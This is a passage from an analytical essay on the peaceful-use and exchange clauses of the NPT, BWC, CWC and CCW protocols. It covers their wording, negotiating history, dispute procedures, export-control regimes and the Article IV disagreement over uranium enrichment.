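- (c) They may not maintain among themselves restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken" that would impede trade or scientific knowledge for peaceful purposes. This includes restrictions in other international agreements.
- (d) They may not use the convention as grounds for measures that it neither provides for nor permits, or use another agreement to pursue an objective inconsistent with it.
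- (e) They undertake to review their existing rules on trade in chemicals and make them consistent with the convention's object and purpose.

The last three points have no equivalent in the NPT or the BWC. Under point (c), a buyer can demand that a supplier repeal a specific licensing rule, whereas a buyer relying on a duty to facilitate has to argue that the supplier did too little.

The word "incompatible" creates the difficulty for the buyer. Article I forbids members to help anyone, in any way, to do what the convention prohibits. An exporting government can argue that a licence requirement is compatible because it prevents such help. On that reading, point (c) would cover only restrictions with no plausible link to preventing weapons. A buyer could answer that inspections already guard against diversion, and that a member in good standing should not face a second check by its suppliers.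 The text supports both arguments. The OPCW describes promoting peaceful exchange while upholding the ban as "a very delicate balancing-act".

The review in point (e) could also lead a government to loosen or tighten its controls. A government might reasonably tighten them, because the convention's object and purpose includes the ban.

Points (b) and (c) also differ in scope. The duty to facilitate in (b) extends to all permitted purposes, which under Article II include law enforcement. The limit on restrictions in (c) covers only industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical and "other peaceful purposes". A police force that wanted to import tear gas could therefore appeal to (b) more easily than to (c).

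Article XI of the CWC has stronger provisions on trade than the NPT and the BWC, but weaker ones on aid. Both earlier treaties require parties that are able to do so to contribute to the further development of peaceful uses, and the NPT mentions developing areas. Article XI contains no such duty. The closest provision in the CWC is in Article VIII, which instructs the annual conference to foster international cooperation in peaceful chemistry.

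### Protection and clearance

Under Article X of the CWC, which covers protection against chemical weapons, members keep the right to develop and trade in protective equipment. They also promise to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, material and information about means of protection. The article also covers assistance, defined to include detectors and alarms, protective equipment, decontaminants, antidotes and advice. The OPCW's secretariat keeps a data bank of freely available information on protection. Each member must contribute to assistance in at least one of three ways: paying into a voluntary fund, agreeing in advance with the OPCW to supply help on demand, or declaring what it could offer in an emergency.

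The CWC's article on protection, more than the NPT, looks like the source of the CCW's exchange clauses. UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II* recounts that negotiators adopted the amended mines protocol on 3 May 1996, after the original rules had failed to contain a worsening landmine problem. Article 11 of that protocol, headed "Technological cooperation and assistance" in *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a booklet from the Geneva demining centre GICHD, begins much like the CWC article. In both, "each" party undertakes to facilitate exchange of "material", whereas the NPT has "all the Parties" and "materials". The mines protocol also shares the CWC's phrase about requests "substantiated by relevant information", but its exchange clause covers the implementation of the protocol and "means of mine clearance" rather than protection against chemical weapons.

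Article 11 also bars parties from imposing "undue restrictions" on providing mine clearance equipment and related information for humanitarian purposes. Parties in a position to assist with clearance must do so, whether through the UN or other bodies, through a UN trust fund, or directly with other countries. Parties may also seek technical help with "specific relevant technology, other than weapons technology", which was meant for armies that needed time to make their mines detectable or self-destructing. The protocol let them defer those changes for up to nine years after it came into force in December 1998, so this provision has probably served its purpose. The rest of Article 11 remains in use, and a draft UNODA report records presentations about it at the parties' 2025 annual conference.

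Similar exchange clauses then appeared in other humanitarian treaties: the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines, the CCW's 2003 Protocol V on unexploded shells and other munitions left behind by war, and the 2008 convention banning cluster munitions.

Article 8 of Protocol V first gives parties the right to participate in exchange, then the duty to facilitate it. It excludes "weapons related technology" from the exchange, and parties need only facilitate it "in accordance with national legislation". An exporting country that already has a law against a transfer can therefore cite that law to refuse it, subject to the same ban on undue restrictions as in the mines protocol. The article is more generous on assistance. Parties in a position to do so must help to mark and clear munitions, educate civilians about the danger and care for victims. A country can also ask the UN for help,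 and the Secretary-General may then assess its needs and recommend appropriate assistance, according to the copy of the protocol held by IHRDA, an African human rights institute.

The CCW clauses differ from the others mainly in the technology they share. Article IV of the NPT covers reactors, fuel and isotopes, which come from the same science as the bomb. Article X of the BWC and Article XI of the CWC likewise cover civil uses of the banned weapon's technology. Under the CCW's clauses, countries share remedies for the weapon, namely metal detectors, protective suits, clearance machines and knowledge of how to dispose of a shell. No protocol offers members commercial explosives for quarrying or lasers for surgery, which are civil uses of the technology in mines and blinding lasers.

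The CCW promises are much safer to keep, because a government that supplies a mine detector does little to help the recipient lay mines, whereas one that supplies a reprocessing plant gives the recipient a way to obtain plutonium. They are also a poor guide to exchanging dual-use technology, because they mostly avoid the conflict between sharing and restraint. Article X of the CWC is closer to the CCW clauses in this respect, although an army that can protect its own troops from gas may find it easier to use gas. The convention addresses that risk by requiring each member to report on its protective programme every year.

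### Trade with countries outside the CWC

A benefit encourages countries to join a treaty only if it is harder to get from outside. Of the four treaties, only the CWC restricts ordinary civil trade with countries because they are non-members. The limits are in its Verification Annex, which has the same legal force as the main articles, as the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* notes.

The CWC's rules on transfers depend on a chemical's schedule. Members may transfer a Schedule 1 chemical, such as sulfur mustard, only to another member, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Both governments must normally notify the OPCW at least 30 days before the transfer, and the recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third country. In 1999 members relaxed the notice period for tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories need for medical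 tests.

Members may not sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members or buy them from non-members. This ban took effect on 29 April 2000, three years after the convention came into force. Until then, exporters could sell to non-members that provided an end-use certificate, a written assurance about what would happen to the chemicals.

Members may still export Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members, but only with a certificate from the importing government. The government must state that the chemicals will serve permitted purposes and that nobody will re-transfer them. It must also list their types, quantities and end uses, and the names and addresses of the final users. The annex required members to consider further measures after five years, but they have not extended the Schedule 2 ban to Schedule 3 chemicals.

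Suppose the ink company with the drum of thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical, wants to sell it abroad. If the licensing law in the company's country allows, it may sell the drum to a factory in Kenya, which belongs to the convention. The exporting government then includes the sale in its yearly figures on exports to each country. The company may not sell the drum to a factory in Egypt, which has never joined, even for a peaceful purpose. It could sell the Egyptian factory triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical common in cosmetics, once the Egyptian government had signed the certificate.

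The WTO says that decisions of the annual conference also guide how members apply the transfer rules. A decision in 2000 exempted weak mixtures and goods packaged for retail sale from the Schedule 2 ban. Buyers in non-member countries can therefore still get finished products that contain a little thiodiglycol.

The ban restricts outsiders more as membership grows. A country that stayed out in 2000 could still trade Schedule 2 chemicals with dozens of other non-members. Today the only non-members are Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. But the penalty is modest for most economies, because industry makes Schedule 2 chemicals only in limited quantities. A government with strong military reasons for staying out is unlikely to join just to trade in chemicals used for dyes and flame retardants.

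The NPT draws no such line. Article III(2) makes supply conditional on safeguards, but only for the material concerned. For many years, a state outside the treaty could therefore buy a reactor and accept inspection of that reactor alone, while members opened their whole civil programme. In 1995, parties tried to correct this by agreeing that new supply should require comprehensive safeguards and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In 2010, they also called for preferential treatment of non-nuclear-weapon states that belong to the treaty, according to documents collected by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Both are conference decisions, and the treaty text still permits the older practice.

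### What a state could claim

A member state's public health institute might order a fermenter for making vaccines, and the supplier's government might refuse an export licence. How far the institute's government could take its complaint would depend largely on the verb in the treaty's promise on peaceful exchange.

| Wording | What a state could claim | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| "Nothing … shall be interpreted as affecting" the right (NPT) | Acceptance that its own civil programme is lawful | Any party that cites the treaty against the programme |
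| "Undertake to facilitate" exchange | A genuine effort, such as fair consideration of a licence, but not delivery | Any other party |
| "Have the right to participate" in exchange | A place in exchanges that already take place | The parties involved in them |
| "In a position to do so shall" contribute | Some help, in a form the giver chooses | Richer parties, which judge their own position |
| Implement so as to avoid "hampering" | Less disruptive inspections or, outside the NPT, regulations | Inspectors and other parties |
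| "Not maintain" incompatible restrictions (CWC) | Repeal of a specific rule | The member that keeps the rule |
| "Undertake to review" trade rules (CWC) | Proof that a review took place | Any other member |
| "Shall not impose undue restrictions" (CCW) | Release of clearance equipment held back without good reason | The exporting party |

Every treaty with an exchange clause uses "facilitate", a relatively weak verb. A supplier that refused every civil order from a fellow member without giving reasons could hardly claim to be facilitating exchange. A single refusal on security grounds is much easier to defend, because the supplier can argue that "fullest possible" exchange didn't include that sale. Companies also own most of the technology, and a government that grants a licence usually can't make them sell, let alone set the price.

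"Not maintain" and "shall not impose" are stronger because they forbid something specific. But someone still has to decide what counts as "incompatible" or "undue", and the treaties differ a good deal on this point.

The NPT has no body that rules on disputes over Article IV. A complaint goes to the review conference, where decisions are customarily made by consensus, so the supplier can block any finding against it. Complaints about inspections have a better route, because the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement repeats the rule against hampering and lets either side take most disputes to arbitration.

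Members of the BWC can consult each other or, as the overview in *Biological Weapons Convention* notes, take an alleged breach to the Security Council. The wording does not limit such complaints to breaches of the ban, so the government that could not get its fermenter could in theory complain of a breach of Article X. But several major exporters of biotechnology hold vetoes on the council, so this route is almost useless.

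Parties to the CCW's mines and munitions protocols can consult each other and raise problems at their conferences, but no one can order an exporter to release a detector. The Secretary-General can only recommend assistance.

Under the CWC, a country can formally dispute a supplier's actions. Article XIV requires the parties to a dispute to consult, and the 41-member Executive Council can offer to mediate or propose a deadline. If the dispute reaches the annual conference, the supplier alone cannot block a decision, because decisions there need only a two-thirds majority. Both sides can agree to go to the International Court of Justice. Even without the supplier's consent, the Council or the conference may ask the court for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises the request. The opinion would not bind the supplier, but it would settle much of the argument over what "incompatible"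 means.

The CWC's institutions can also enforce the condition against a country that breaks the ban. If a member ignores a request to correct its conduct, the conference may, on the Council's recommendation, restrict or suspend its rights under the convention. In 2021, members used this power to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office, but they did not restrict its access to chemicals. The NPT has no equivalent procedure, though the IAEA's statute allows the agency's board to cut off assistance to a state that fails to correct a safeguards breach.

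The most enforceable promise in any of these texts is emergency protection under Article X of the CWC. A member that believes someone has used or threatened to use chemical weapons against it has a right to request help. The OPCW's director-general must pass the request within 12 hours to the countries that have volunteered emergency aid, and must open an investigation within 24. He then has 72 hours to report, although he may extend that. The Executive Council meets within a day of receiving the report and decides within another day whether to send more help, by a simple majority instead of its usual two-thirds. Without extensions, the process takes about six days. A country can get gas masks and antidotes this way, but the treaty sets no deadline for handling a request for a chemical plant.

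## What the negotiating records show

The promise of exchange in the NPT, which later treaties copied, took shape over three years of negotiation. The first American and Soviet drafts, of August and September 1965, had no article on peaceful use. Such an article appeared in 1967, and countries without nuclear weapons then strengthened it phrase by phrase. Conference records and the standard histories show fairly well who asked for each phrase and what they had to concede. It is much harder to find a government that joined any of the four treaties because of such a promise.

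### The NPT: a balance of obligations

The UN General Assembly's first resolutions against the spread of nuclear weapons, which Ireland sponsored, dealt only with the weapons. In November 1965 the Assembly gave the negotiators five principles, one of which called for an "acceptable balance" of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who took part in the talks, wrote the standard history of them, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980). It treats peaceful uses, peaceful nuclear explosions and security guarantees as attempts to meet this principle. The Security Council dealt with the guarantees separately, in a resolution of June 1968. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, describes the resolution as giving positive security assurances, which are promises of help against a nuclear threat, to non-nuclear states that joined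 the treaty.

Delegates drafted the NPT at the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva. According to the Wilson Center's *Mexican Leadership in Addressing Nuclear Risks, 1962-1968*, the United States and the Soviet Union had formed the committee by adding eight neutral and non-aligned countries, including Mexico, to a deadlocked group of ten NATO and Warsaw Pact governments. On 24 August 1967 the two superpowers submitted identical drafts with a one-paragraph Article IV. It recognised the inalienable right to peaceful nuclear energy and the rights to take part in exchanges of information and to contribute to civil applications, but it did not require any country to share anything.

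The right itself caused little argument. Shaker found unanimity throughout the talks that the treaty should not hamper access to civil nuclear technology. The bargaining was about duties, and six countries' requests show how far it went:

| Country | What it asked for | What it got | Joined the NPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | A separate paragraph for the right, exchange of "scientific and technological" information, and a duty to contribute | All three, in the draft of January 1968 | 1969 |
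| Nigeria | "Undertake to facilitate" exchange in place of a right to participate | Both phrases side by side | 1968 |
| Italy | Assured supply of nuclear material and equipment | The words "equipment" and "materials" | 1975 |
| Chile | Attention to poorer countries' needs | "Due consideration for the needs of the developing areas" | 1995 |
| Romania | Peaceful use "on a basis of equality" | Nothing; Canada thought "without discrimination" already meant this | 1970 |
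| Brazil | A right to make nuclear explosives for civil use | Nothing | 1998 |

Nigeria's delegate argued that a right to participate meant little if the countries with the technology had no obligation to respond. Italy had few fuels of its own and depended mainly on the United States for enriched uranium. Its delegation wanted the treaty to protect the supply of uranium and plutonium, and thought the article, though well intentioned, would otherwise have little practical effect. In August 1967 its foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, had proposed that the nuclear powers regularly transfer fissile material to the other members. Delegates praised the idea but never seriously examined it.

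In March 1968 the United States still thought the Nigerian and Italian changes unnecessary, but it accepted versions of both that spring, when the draft went to the General Assembly and the superpowers needed votes. Mexico's president had told his delegation to change the text so that more countries would support it, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum for Presidential Approval* (1968). The Assembly commended the treaty on 12 June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Its resolution also included an assurance that signatories "will be able to acquire" nuclear material and equipment, which is closer to what Italy wanted than anything in the treaty.

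American officials described the new duty differently to different audiences. The US representative told the General Assembly that it was a "commitment to action" by the nuclear powers and all others able to contribute. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told a Senate committee that parties would have to cooperate only as far as they were in a position to, and that reciprocity might be a factor. Canada likewise expected cooperative projects with shared responsibilities rather than unlimited gifts.

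Some of the superpowers' offers required almost no sacrifice from them. The preamble's promise of technological by-products from work on nuclear explosives addressed a worry, strongest in West Germany and Switzerland, that countries without a weapons programme would fall behind industrially. The American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, called these by-products "infinitesimal", and Sweden said its civil research did not need them. Egypt's delegation objected to mentioning them at all, because that would legitimise the military programmes that the treaty was supposed to help end.

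Mexico also proposed terms for peaceful nuclear explosions. *The Mexican Amendments*, an American cable published by the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute, contains the text. An international body would handle requests without discrimination, and the nuclear powers would charge as little as possible for the devices. Much of this went into Article V of the NPT. Brazil wanted to make the devices itself, but the superpowers refused to allow it.

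*International Nuclear Controls* (2021), a set of lecture notes by NuclearPolicy101, places the whole peaceful-use bargain late in the talks, when negotiators had begun to worry that the superpowers' growing arsenals would push other countries to arm. The dates of Article IV fit that account, but the demand for a balance is older. The 1965 principle did not specify whether technology, disarmament or protection would provide that balance.

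### The BWC: a promise without inspectors

Negotiators on biological weapons had fewer concessions to trade. Britain proposed a separate ban in 1968 and submitted a draft in July 1969, while the Soviet Union still wanted one treaty for chemical and biological weapons. That November, President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for a treaty. His advisers thought they had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons. In March 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies stopped insisting on a joint treaty and submitted a draft covering only biological weapons and toxins. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts that August, as they had for the NPT.

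The BWC's clause on peaceful exchange was added to the draft during 1971 and appears to have come from the Soviet bloc's text. Britain had concentrated on the ban and on how to respond to breaches, and had proposed that the UN Secretary-General investigate any alleged use of biological weapons. That proposal was the closest the draft came to providing for inspection, but the superpowers replaced it that year with complaints to the Security Council.

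The NPT's promise of exchange helped make up for unequal duties and inspections, but the BWC had neither. The simplest explanation for the BWC's Article X is that the same governments had recently agreed on suitable wording in the same Geneva forum and reused it. Biologists and vaccine makers also had reason to want assurance that the ban would not be used against them.

### The CWC and the Australia Group's pledge

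The chemical negotiations took far longer, and a supplier group was already operating by the time they ended. In the 1980s, Iraq attacked Iran with chemical weapons made partly with ingredients and equipment from Western companies. Exporting countries responded by coordinating their licensing rules, and in 1985 they began to meet as the Australia Group. Most developing countries had no say in the group's export control lists.

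Several delegations objected that the CWC would require them to admit inspectors, while governments that had privately agreed on export controls could still refuse them shipments. They wanted the treaty to end such controls between members. The exporters did not want to give up the controls before anyone knew whether the inspections worked. The Conference on Disarmament, the successor to the committee that had drafted the NPT, decided by consensus, so each side had a veto.

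The compromise of summer 1992 had two parts. Article XI ruled out "incompatible" trade restrictions between parties to the convention without naming the Australia Group. In a statement to the conference on 6 August, Australia's ambassador, Paul O'Sullivan, committed the group's members to reviewing their controls in light of how the convention was implemented, "with the aim of removing" them for parties that fully complied with their obligations.

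The conference sent the finished text to the General Assembly about a month later, and 130 countries signed it in January 1993. No other case among the four treaties links an objection about civil trade so closely to a concession that helped secure agreement. But the pledge was cautious. It had no deadline, stated an aim rather than promising a result, and left the exporters to judge who was in full compliance. Both sides could therefore accept the treaty while expecting different things from the pledge, and they have argued over it ever since.

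### Protocol IV: protecting other military lasers

The negotiators of Protocol IV of the CCW worried that a ban on blinding laser weapons would also restrict the lasers armies already used for range-finding and guidance. They were able to agree because the protocol protected lawful military uses of lasers, rather than peaceful science.

Sweden had pressed for a ban on blinding laser weapons since the 1970s, with little success. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, recalls that most governments regarded them as science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross, where she was a lawyer, campaigned for the ban and held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. When government experts first discussed a protocol, 12 of the 13 countries that spoke supported a ban, but many wanted wording that protected range-finders and target designators.

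By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol on blinding lasers, and the chairman had a draft that exempted incidental blinding by legitimate lasers. Only the United States opposed any protocol. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties for legitimate lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits" (Arkin, *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, 1995).

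Washington reversed its position on 1 September, three weeks before the review conference opened in Vienna. Several things had happened in the meantime:

- A Chinese company, Norinco, had advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes, which suggested that such weapons would soon spread.
- Human Rights Watch had published details of ten American laser weapon programmes.
- Fifty-one members of Congress had written to the defence secretary, William Perry, asking him to prohibit deliberate blinding.

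*Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996) reports that Perry found little support among senior officers for blinding as a method of war. Jan Lodal, a Pentagon official, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. The US Marine Corps had warned that its own troops risked permanent blindness when they looked towards an enemy through binoculars.

In the new policy, the Pentagon renounced lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and called other laser systems "absolutely vital to our modern military". Parts of the department evidently had not expected the change. On 31 August, the day before the announcement, the army awarded a $16.8 million contract for a rifle-mounted laser, part of a $275 million programme for about 2,500 of them. The Pentagon cancelled the programme on 5 October, while the Vienna conference was settling the protocol's wording.

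#### Drafting in Vienna

The United States supplied most of the definition of the banned laser weapon, but delegations disagreed about what "specifically designed" meant. The Americans understood it to include a laser with blinding as one of several functions, while France took "specifically" to mean "exclusively". Britain preferred the word "primarily". Under the French reading, a manufacturer could have escaped the ban by adding a second use. The ICRC persuaded the delegates to put the American meaning into the text.

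Delegates found it harder to agree on an outright ban on blinding as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a range-finder could face war crimes charges. Britain said it would have to restrict its normal use of lasers, which would make its other weapons less accurate. Germany replied that governments should worry more about soldiers being blinded than about soldiers being prosecuted. The delegates eventually replaced the proposed ban with a duty on governments to take feasible precautions.

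In informal talks on the evening of 3 October, a small group of delegations also added lasers "used against optical equipment" to the exemption for incidental blinding. Doswald-Beck, who otherwise follows the drafting closely, could not reconstruct how they reached this result. She thinks some delegations accepted the article on precautions in return for the addition. She and Peters both argue that the addition should not excuse an attack on someone using binoculars, because the beam passes through the lenses and injures the eye without damaging the binoculars.

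Ten countries also wanted to ban production. Four countries objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. The chairman agreed that the inspections would have to be intrusive. Austria's proposed ban on transfers survived after sceptical delegations obtained new instructions from their capitals.

Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014), a campaign paper written for talks on autonomous weapons, concludes that many major military powers could accept the ban because it was limited to anti-personnel lasers. The drafting record supports this, as does Peters, who attended the negotiations for Human Rights Watch and disliked the exemptions. But the January 1995 draft had already exempted incidental blinding, and the United States still opposed it. The main change by September was in the US opinion of the weapon. Protecting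 other lasers made a ban acceptable to governments that had little wish to blind people, but it might not have persuaded an army that considered blinding lasers essential.

### Did the guarantees win members?

West Germany comes closest to the bargain that supporters of peaceful-use guarantees describe. In April 1967 its foreign minister, Willy Brandt, told parliament that the country would accept nothing that hindered peaceful nuclear energy, because its future as a modern industrial state depended on it. His government would have found it very hard to sign a treaty without a guarantee. But Brandt was asking other countries not to interfere with an industry that West Germany already had, so his condition is little evidence of the value of promised aid. West Germany and Italy did not ratify until 1975, after the European Community agreed with the IAEA on how inspections would work. Both also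 had American nuclear protection through NATO, which reduced their need for a bomb.

Mexico did more than any other country to strengthen Article IV, and it had already given up nuclear weapons. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans them in Latin America, opened for signature in February 1967, six months before the superpowers submitted the first version of the article. That treaty also preserved the right to peaceful use, but it offered no comparable promise of exchange. Mexican officials argued that a region without nuclear weapons would not waste money on an arms race, and they saw the NPT as a step towards general disarmament. Security motives seem to have been enough for Mexico to give up nuclear weapons. Chile got the wording it wanted on developing areas and then stayed out of the NPT for 27 years.

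Security also explains the most important refusal to join the NPT, India's. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, a collection of declassified American documents, records that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi wanted to keep the option of nuclear weapons because of China and Pakistan. No offer of reactors would have removed that concern. The documents also show that Australia feared security in the western Pacific might worsen, and that Italy resented the "second-class status" of countries without the bomb, a complaint about prestige as much as technology.

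García Robles (1968) wrote in *Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles* that Argentina and Brazil recognised the treaty's value but would not back it while it prohibited peaceful nuclear explosions. Their objection suggests that the scope of a peaceful-use guarantee can matter to a government. It may also have been a respectable way to keep a weapons option open, since a country that could make a civil nuclear explosive could make a bomb.

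The guarantee was a weaker incentive to join the NPT because countries outside the treaty could still receive nuclear help. The Soviet delegate told the Geneva committee only that members would have "a greater degree of confidence" in cooperation. When a senator asked whether the treaty distinguished between signatories and other countries, the American secretary of state, William Rogers, said he did not think so. In September 1968 Pakistan proposed that nuclear assistance go only to countries that had signed the NPT or given a comparable commitment. India and others objected, and the conference reduced the proposal to a request that students and scientists have access to laboratories.

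The other treaties offer no clearer case. I know of no record of a government making its BWC membership depend on Article X, and the United States had given up its biological weapons before the article existed. Iran, whose soldiers Iraq had gassed, had a strong security reason to join the CWC regardless of what the Australia Group did. Egypt refused to join the CWC because Israel would not join the NPT. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus.

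The peaceful-use guarantees probably did more to secure agreement on the treaties' wording than to persuade individual states to join. Developing countries could have held up the CWC in 1992, and the superpowers wanted a large majority for the NPT in 1968. In both cases, a concession on peaceful use was a reasonable way to win support. Once a treaty was open for signature, each government could weigh it against its own military position, and governments often decided for reasons other than the guarantees.

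### What drafting history can prove

Lawyers use these records more narrowly, to establish what a treaty's words mean. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out the rules for interpretation. It does not apply directly to treaties concluded before it came into force in 1980, but courts treat these rules as customary law, so they also cover the NPT and the BWC.

Under Article 31, an interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter must also consider later agreements between the parties and any consistent practice that shows how they understand the text. Article 32 allows drafting history as a supplementary means of interpretation. It can confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, but it can determine the meaning only if interpretation under Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous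 or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

The negotiating record would only partly support a country that wanted to use Article IV of the NPT to demand uranium. Nigeria's amendment and the American statement in New York confirm that facilitating exchange is a duty. But Italy had asked for assured supply and got only the words "equipment" and "materials" added to the text, which suggests that the drafters considered a stronger promise and declined to make it. The General Assembly's assurance that signatories would be able to acquire material is part of the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty, but not a treaty obligation. Seaborg's testimony is weaker evidence still, because he was explaining the text to American senators and the other parties had not agreed to his reading.

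The Federation of American Scientists' *Fighting Proliferation* describes a broader dispute over how members should carry out the NPT's provisions on exchange. Those provisions have a substantial negotiating record behind them, but some critics argue that the ban in Articles I and II should govern how they are applied. The Vienna rules do not automatically favor either side. A long record of requests for technology cannot override Article IV's condition that peaceful use conform to the ban, but the parties also promised exchange in the same treaty, and the ban's importance does not cancel that promise.

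Agreement among all the parties carries more weight than one delegation's speech. In Vienna in 1995, delegates agreed that the laser protocol should cover civil wars, and their committee recorded this in its report. They left it out of the protocol because the wording was to come from the landmine talks, which had broken down. Under Article 31, an agreement that all the parties make in connection with a treaty can count as part of its context, so the report is useful evidence, though a clear article would have been better. In 2001 the parties amended the CCW itself to extend its scope to civil wars. Mexico, Ecuador and Iran declared that the protocol outlawed deliberate blinding, but the American delegation objected. The three declarations are evidence of what those governments believed they were accepting, but cannot establish a common understanding.

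The Australia Group's pledge is harder to classify because only some of the future CWC members made it, and it is not in the convention. A developing country could argue that the other members accepted it as an instrument related to the treaty, which would make it part of the context for interpreting the treaty, or that it helps to explain the word "incompatible" in Article XI. International law can also hold a government to a public promise if the government intended to be bound. But even if one of these arguments succeeds, the exporters promised only to review their controls with the aim of removing them, so a government that reviewed its controls and kept them can claim to have done what it promised.

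## Disputes over export controls and uranium enrichment

No article of the NPT mentions enrichment, yet governments have argued over it more than over any other technology that the four treaties do not ban. Disputes in chemistry and biology have mostly concerned export licences for particular goods, such as precursors and fermenters.

### From reactor fuel to bomb material

Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. An enrichment plant divides it into a product with more of that isotope and waste with less. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). Making P kilograms of product from F kilograms of feed, with W kilograms of waste left over, takes

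SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. If the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235, a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent takes about 193 units. Most of the work comes early, while the plant still has a great mass of unwanted uranium to remove.

| Enrichment | Typical use | Share of the work towards 90% |
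|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | Power station fuel | 69% |
| 20% | Research reactor fuel | 90% |
| 60% | Very few civil uses | 98% |
| 90% | Weapons | 100% |

A plant that fuels one large power reactor makes around 20 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent a year. The same enrichment capacity could instead produce more than 20 of the IAEA's "significant quantities" of highly enriched uranium, each roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors would probably notice the switch, but they could not stop it. A country that has only a reactor and buys its fuel abroad cannot make this switch, which is why suppliers will sell reactors to countries to which they would never sell centrifuges.

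### Three readings of Article IV

Iran, Canada and Britain each interpreted Article IV differently at one meeting of the NPT review conference in May 2026, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Main Committee III* (2026).

Iran's delegate said that the right to peaceful use is subject to no conditions, and that the NPT sets no numerical ceiling on enrichment, so enriching to 60 per cent is not in itself prohibited. Russia's envoy to the IAEA, Mikhail Ulyanov, also defends Iran's programme as an "inalienable right", according to the Iranian state outlet PressTV (*Russia dismisses US call for Iran to abandon ‘inalienable right’*, 2026).

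Good evidence supports much of Iran's reading. Brazil, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands have all enriched uranium as non-nuclear-weapon states, and other parties did not treat their plants as breaches. William Foster, who ran the US disarmament agency, told senators in July 1968 that enrichment for a peaceful programme would not violate Article II if it was under safeguards. The 2010 review conference agreed to respect each country's fuel-cycle policies. But Iran goes beyond the text when it denies any conditions, because Article IV requires conformity with Articles I and II.

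Canada's delegate said that all parties have the right to develop, produce and use nuclear technology, as long as they fully comply with the treaty. This reading is appealing because other countries accept a civil enrichment plant only if they trust its owner's declarations. But the NPT does not specify who decides that a country has stopped complying, or how long that country then loses the right. Article IV also does not list Article III, on safeguards, among its conditions, and most of the findings against Iran concern safeguards.

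Britain's delegate said that the NPT "does not confer a standalone right" to enrichment or reprocessing, and that Article IV does not automatically entitle states to sensitive technology. The United States has held a similar view for years. Wendy Sherman, then its chief negotiator with Iran, told the Senate in 2013 that Article IV does not mention enrichment. The negotiating record supports this reading, because Italy asked for an assured supply of nuclear material in 1968 and did not get it.

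Part of the disagreement comes from using "right" to mean both permission to enrich and a claim to other countries' help. Britain has a strong case that no party is obliged to supply another with a centrifuge plant. Its case is weaker if it means that a country in good standing needs someone's approval to build its own, since the treaty bans nuclear explosives but not fuel-cycle work. Iran's case for permission is fairly strong in general, but its safeguards record makes it a poor test of what a compliant country may do.

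### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Exporting countries set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The group now has 48 members, which decide by consensus. Its guidelines are not legally binding, but members carry them out through their own licensing laws. In 1992, the guidelines began requiring comprehensive safeguards as a condition of nuclear supply, three years before the NPT's parties endorsed the same rule.

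For enrichment and reprocessing, the guidelines at first asked suppliers only to exercise restraint. In June 2011 the group agreed on specific criteria. A buyer should

- belong to the NPT and comply fully with it
- not be the subject of an IAEA report of a safeguards breach that is before the agency's board
- have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol or, until then, a regional accounting arrangement that the IAEA's board has approved
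- give the supplier's government assurances about non-explosive use, permanent safeguards and re-export
- apply the group's export guidelines and accepted standards of safety and physical protection.

The regional alternative suits Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other's plants and had not accepted additional protocols. Meeting every criterion does not entitle a buyer to a sale. Suppliers should avoid sharing the knowledge needed to build centrifuges, so a customer may receive the machines as sealed "black boxes" that it can run but not copy.

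Developing countries object that an informal club has added conditions to a treaty it had no authority to amend. The additional protocol, for example, is voluntary under the NPT. In the May 2026 debate, Cameroon proposed that any measure limiting the right to peaceful use "must be justified under the provision of the treaty" and face periodic review by the treaty's parties. China, which has belonged to the suppliers' group since 2004, supported calls to eliminate "excessively restrictive and discriminatory" controls.

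Norway told the same meeting that export controls strengthen peaceful cooperation by building trust, and Japan and Canada made similar arguments. Canada also objected to a call in the first draft of the outcome document to eliminate undue constraints, although the parties had accepted similar words in 2010. The exporters are right that a company will sell a reactor more readily if it does not expect the customer to build a bomb. That is a good reason to have controls, but not a reason to exclude the countries subject to them from writing the rules.

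#### The exception for India

On 6 September 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group let its members sell nuclear fuel and reactors to India, although India is outside the NPT and does not accept comprehensive safeguards. The United States had pressed for the exception. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to drop their objections.

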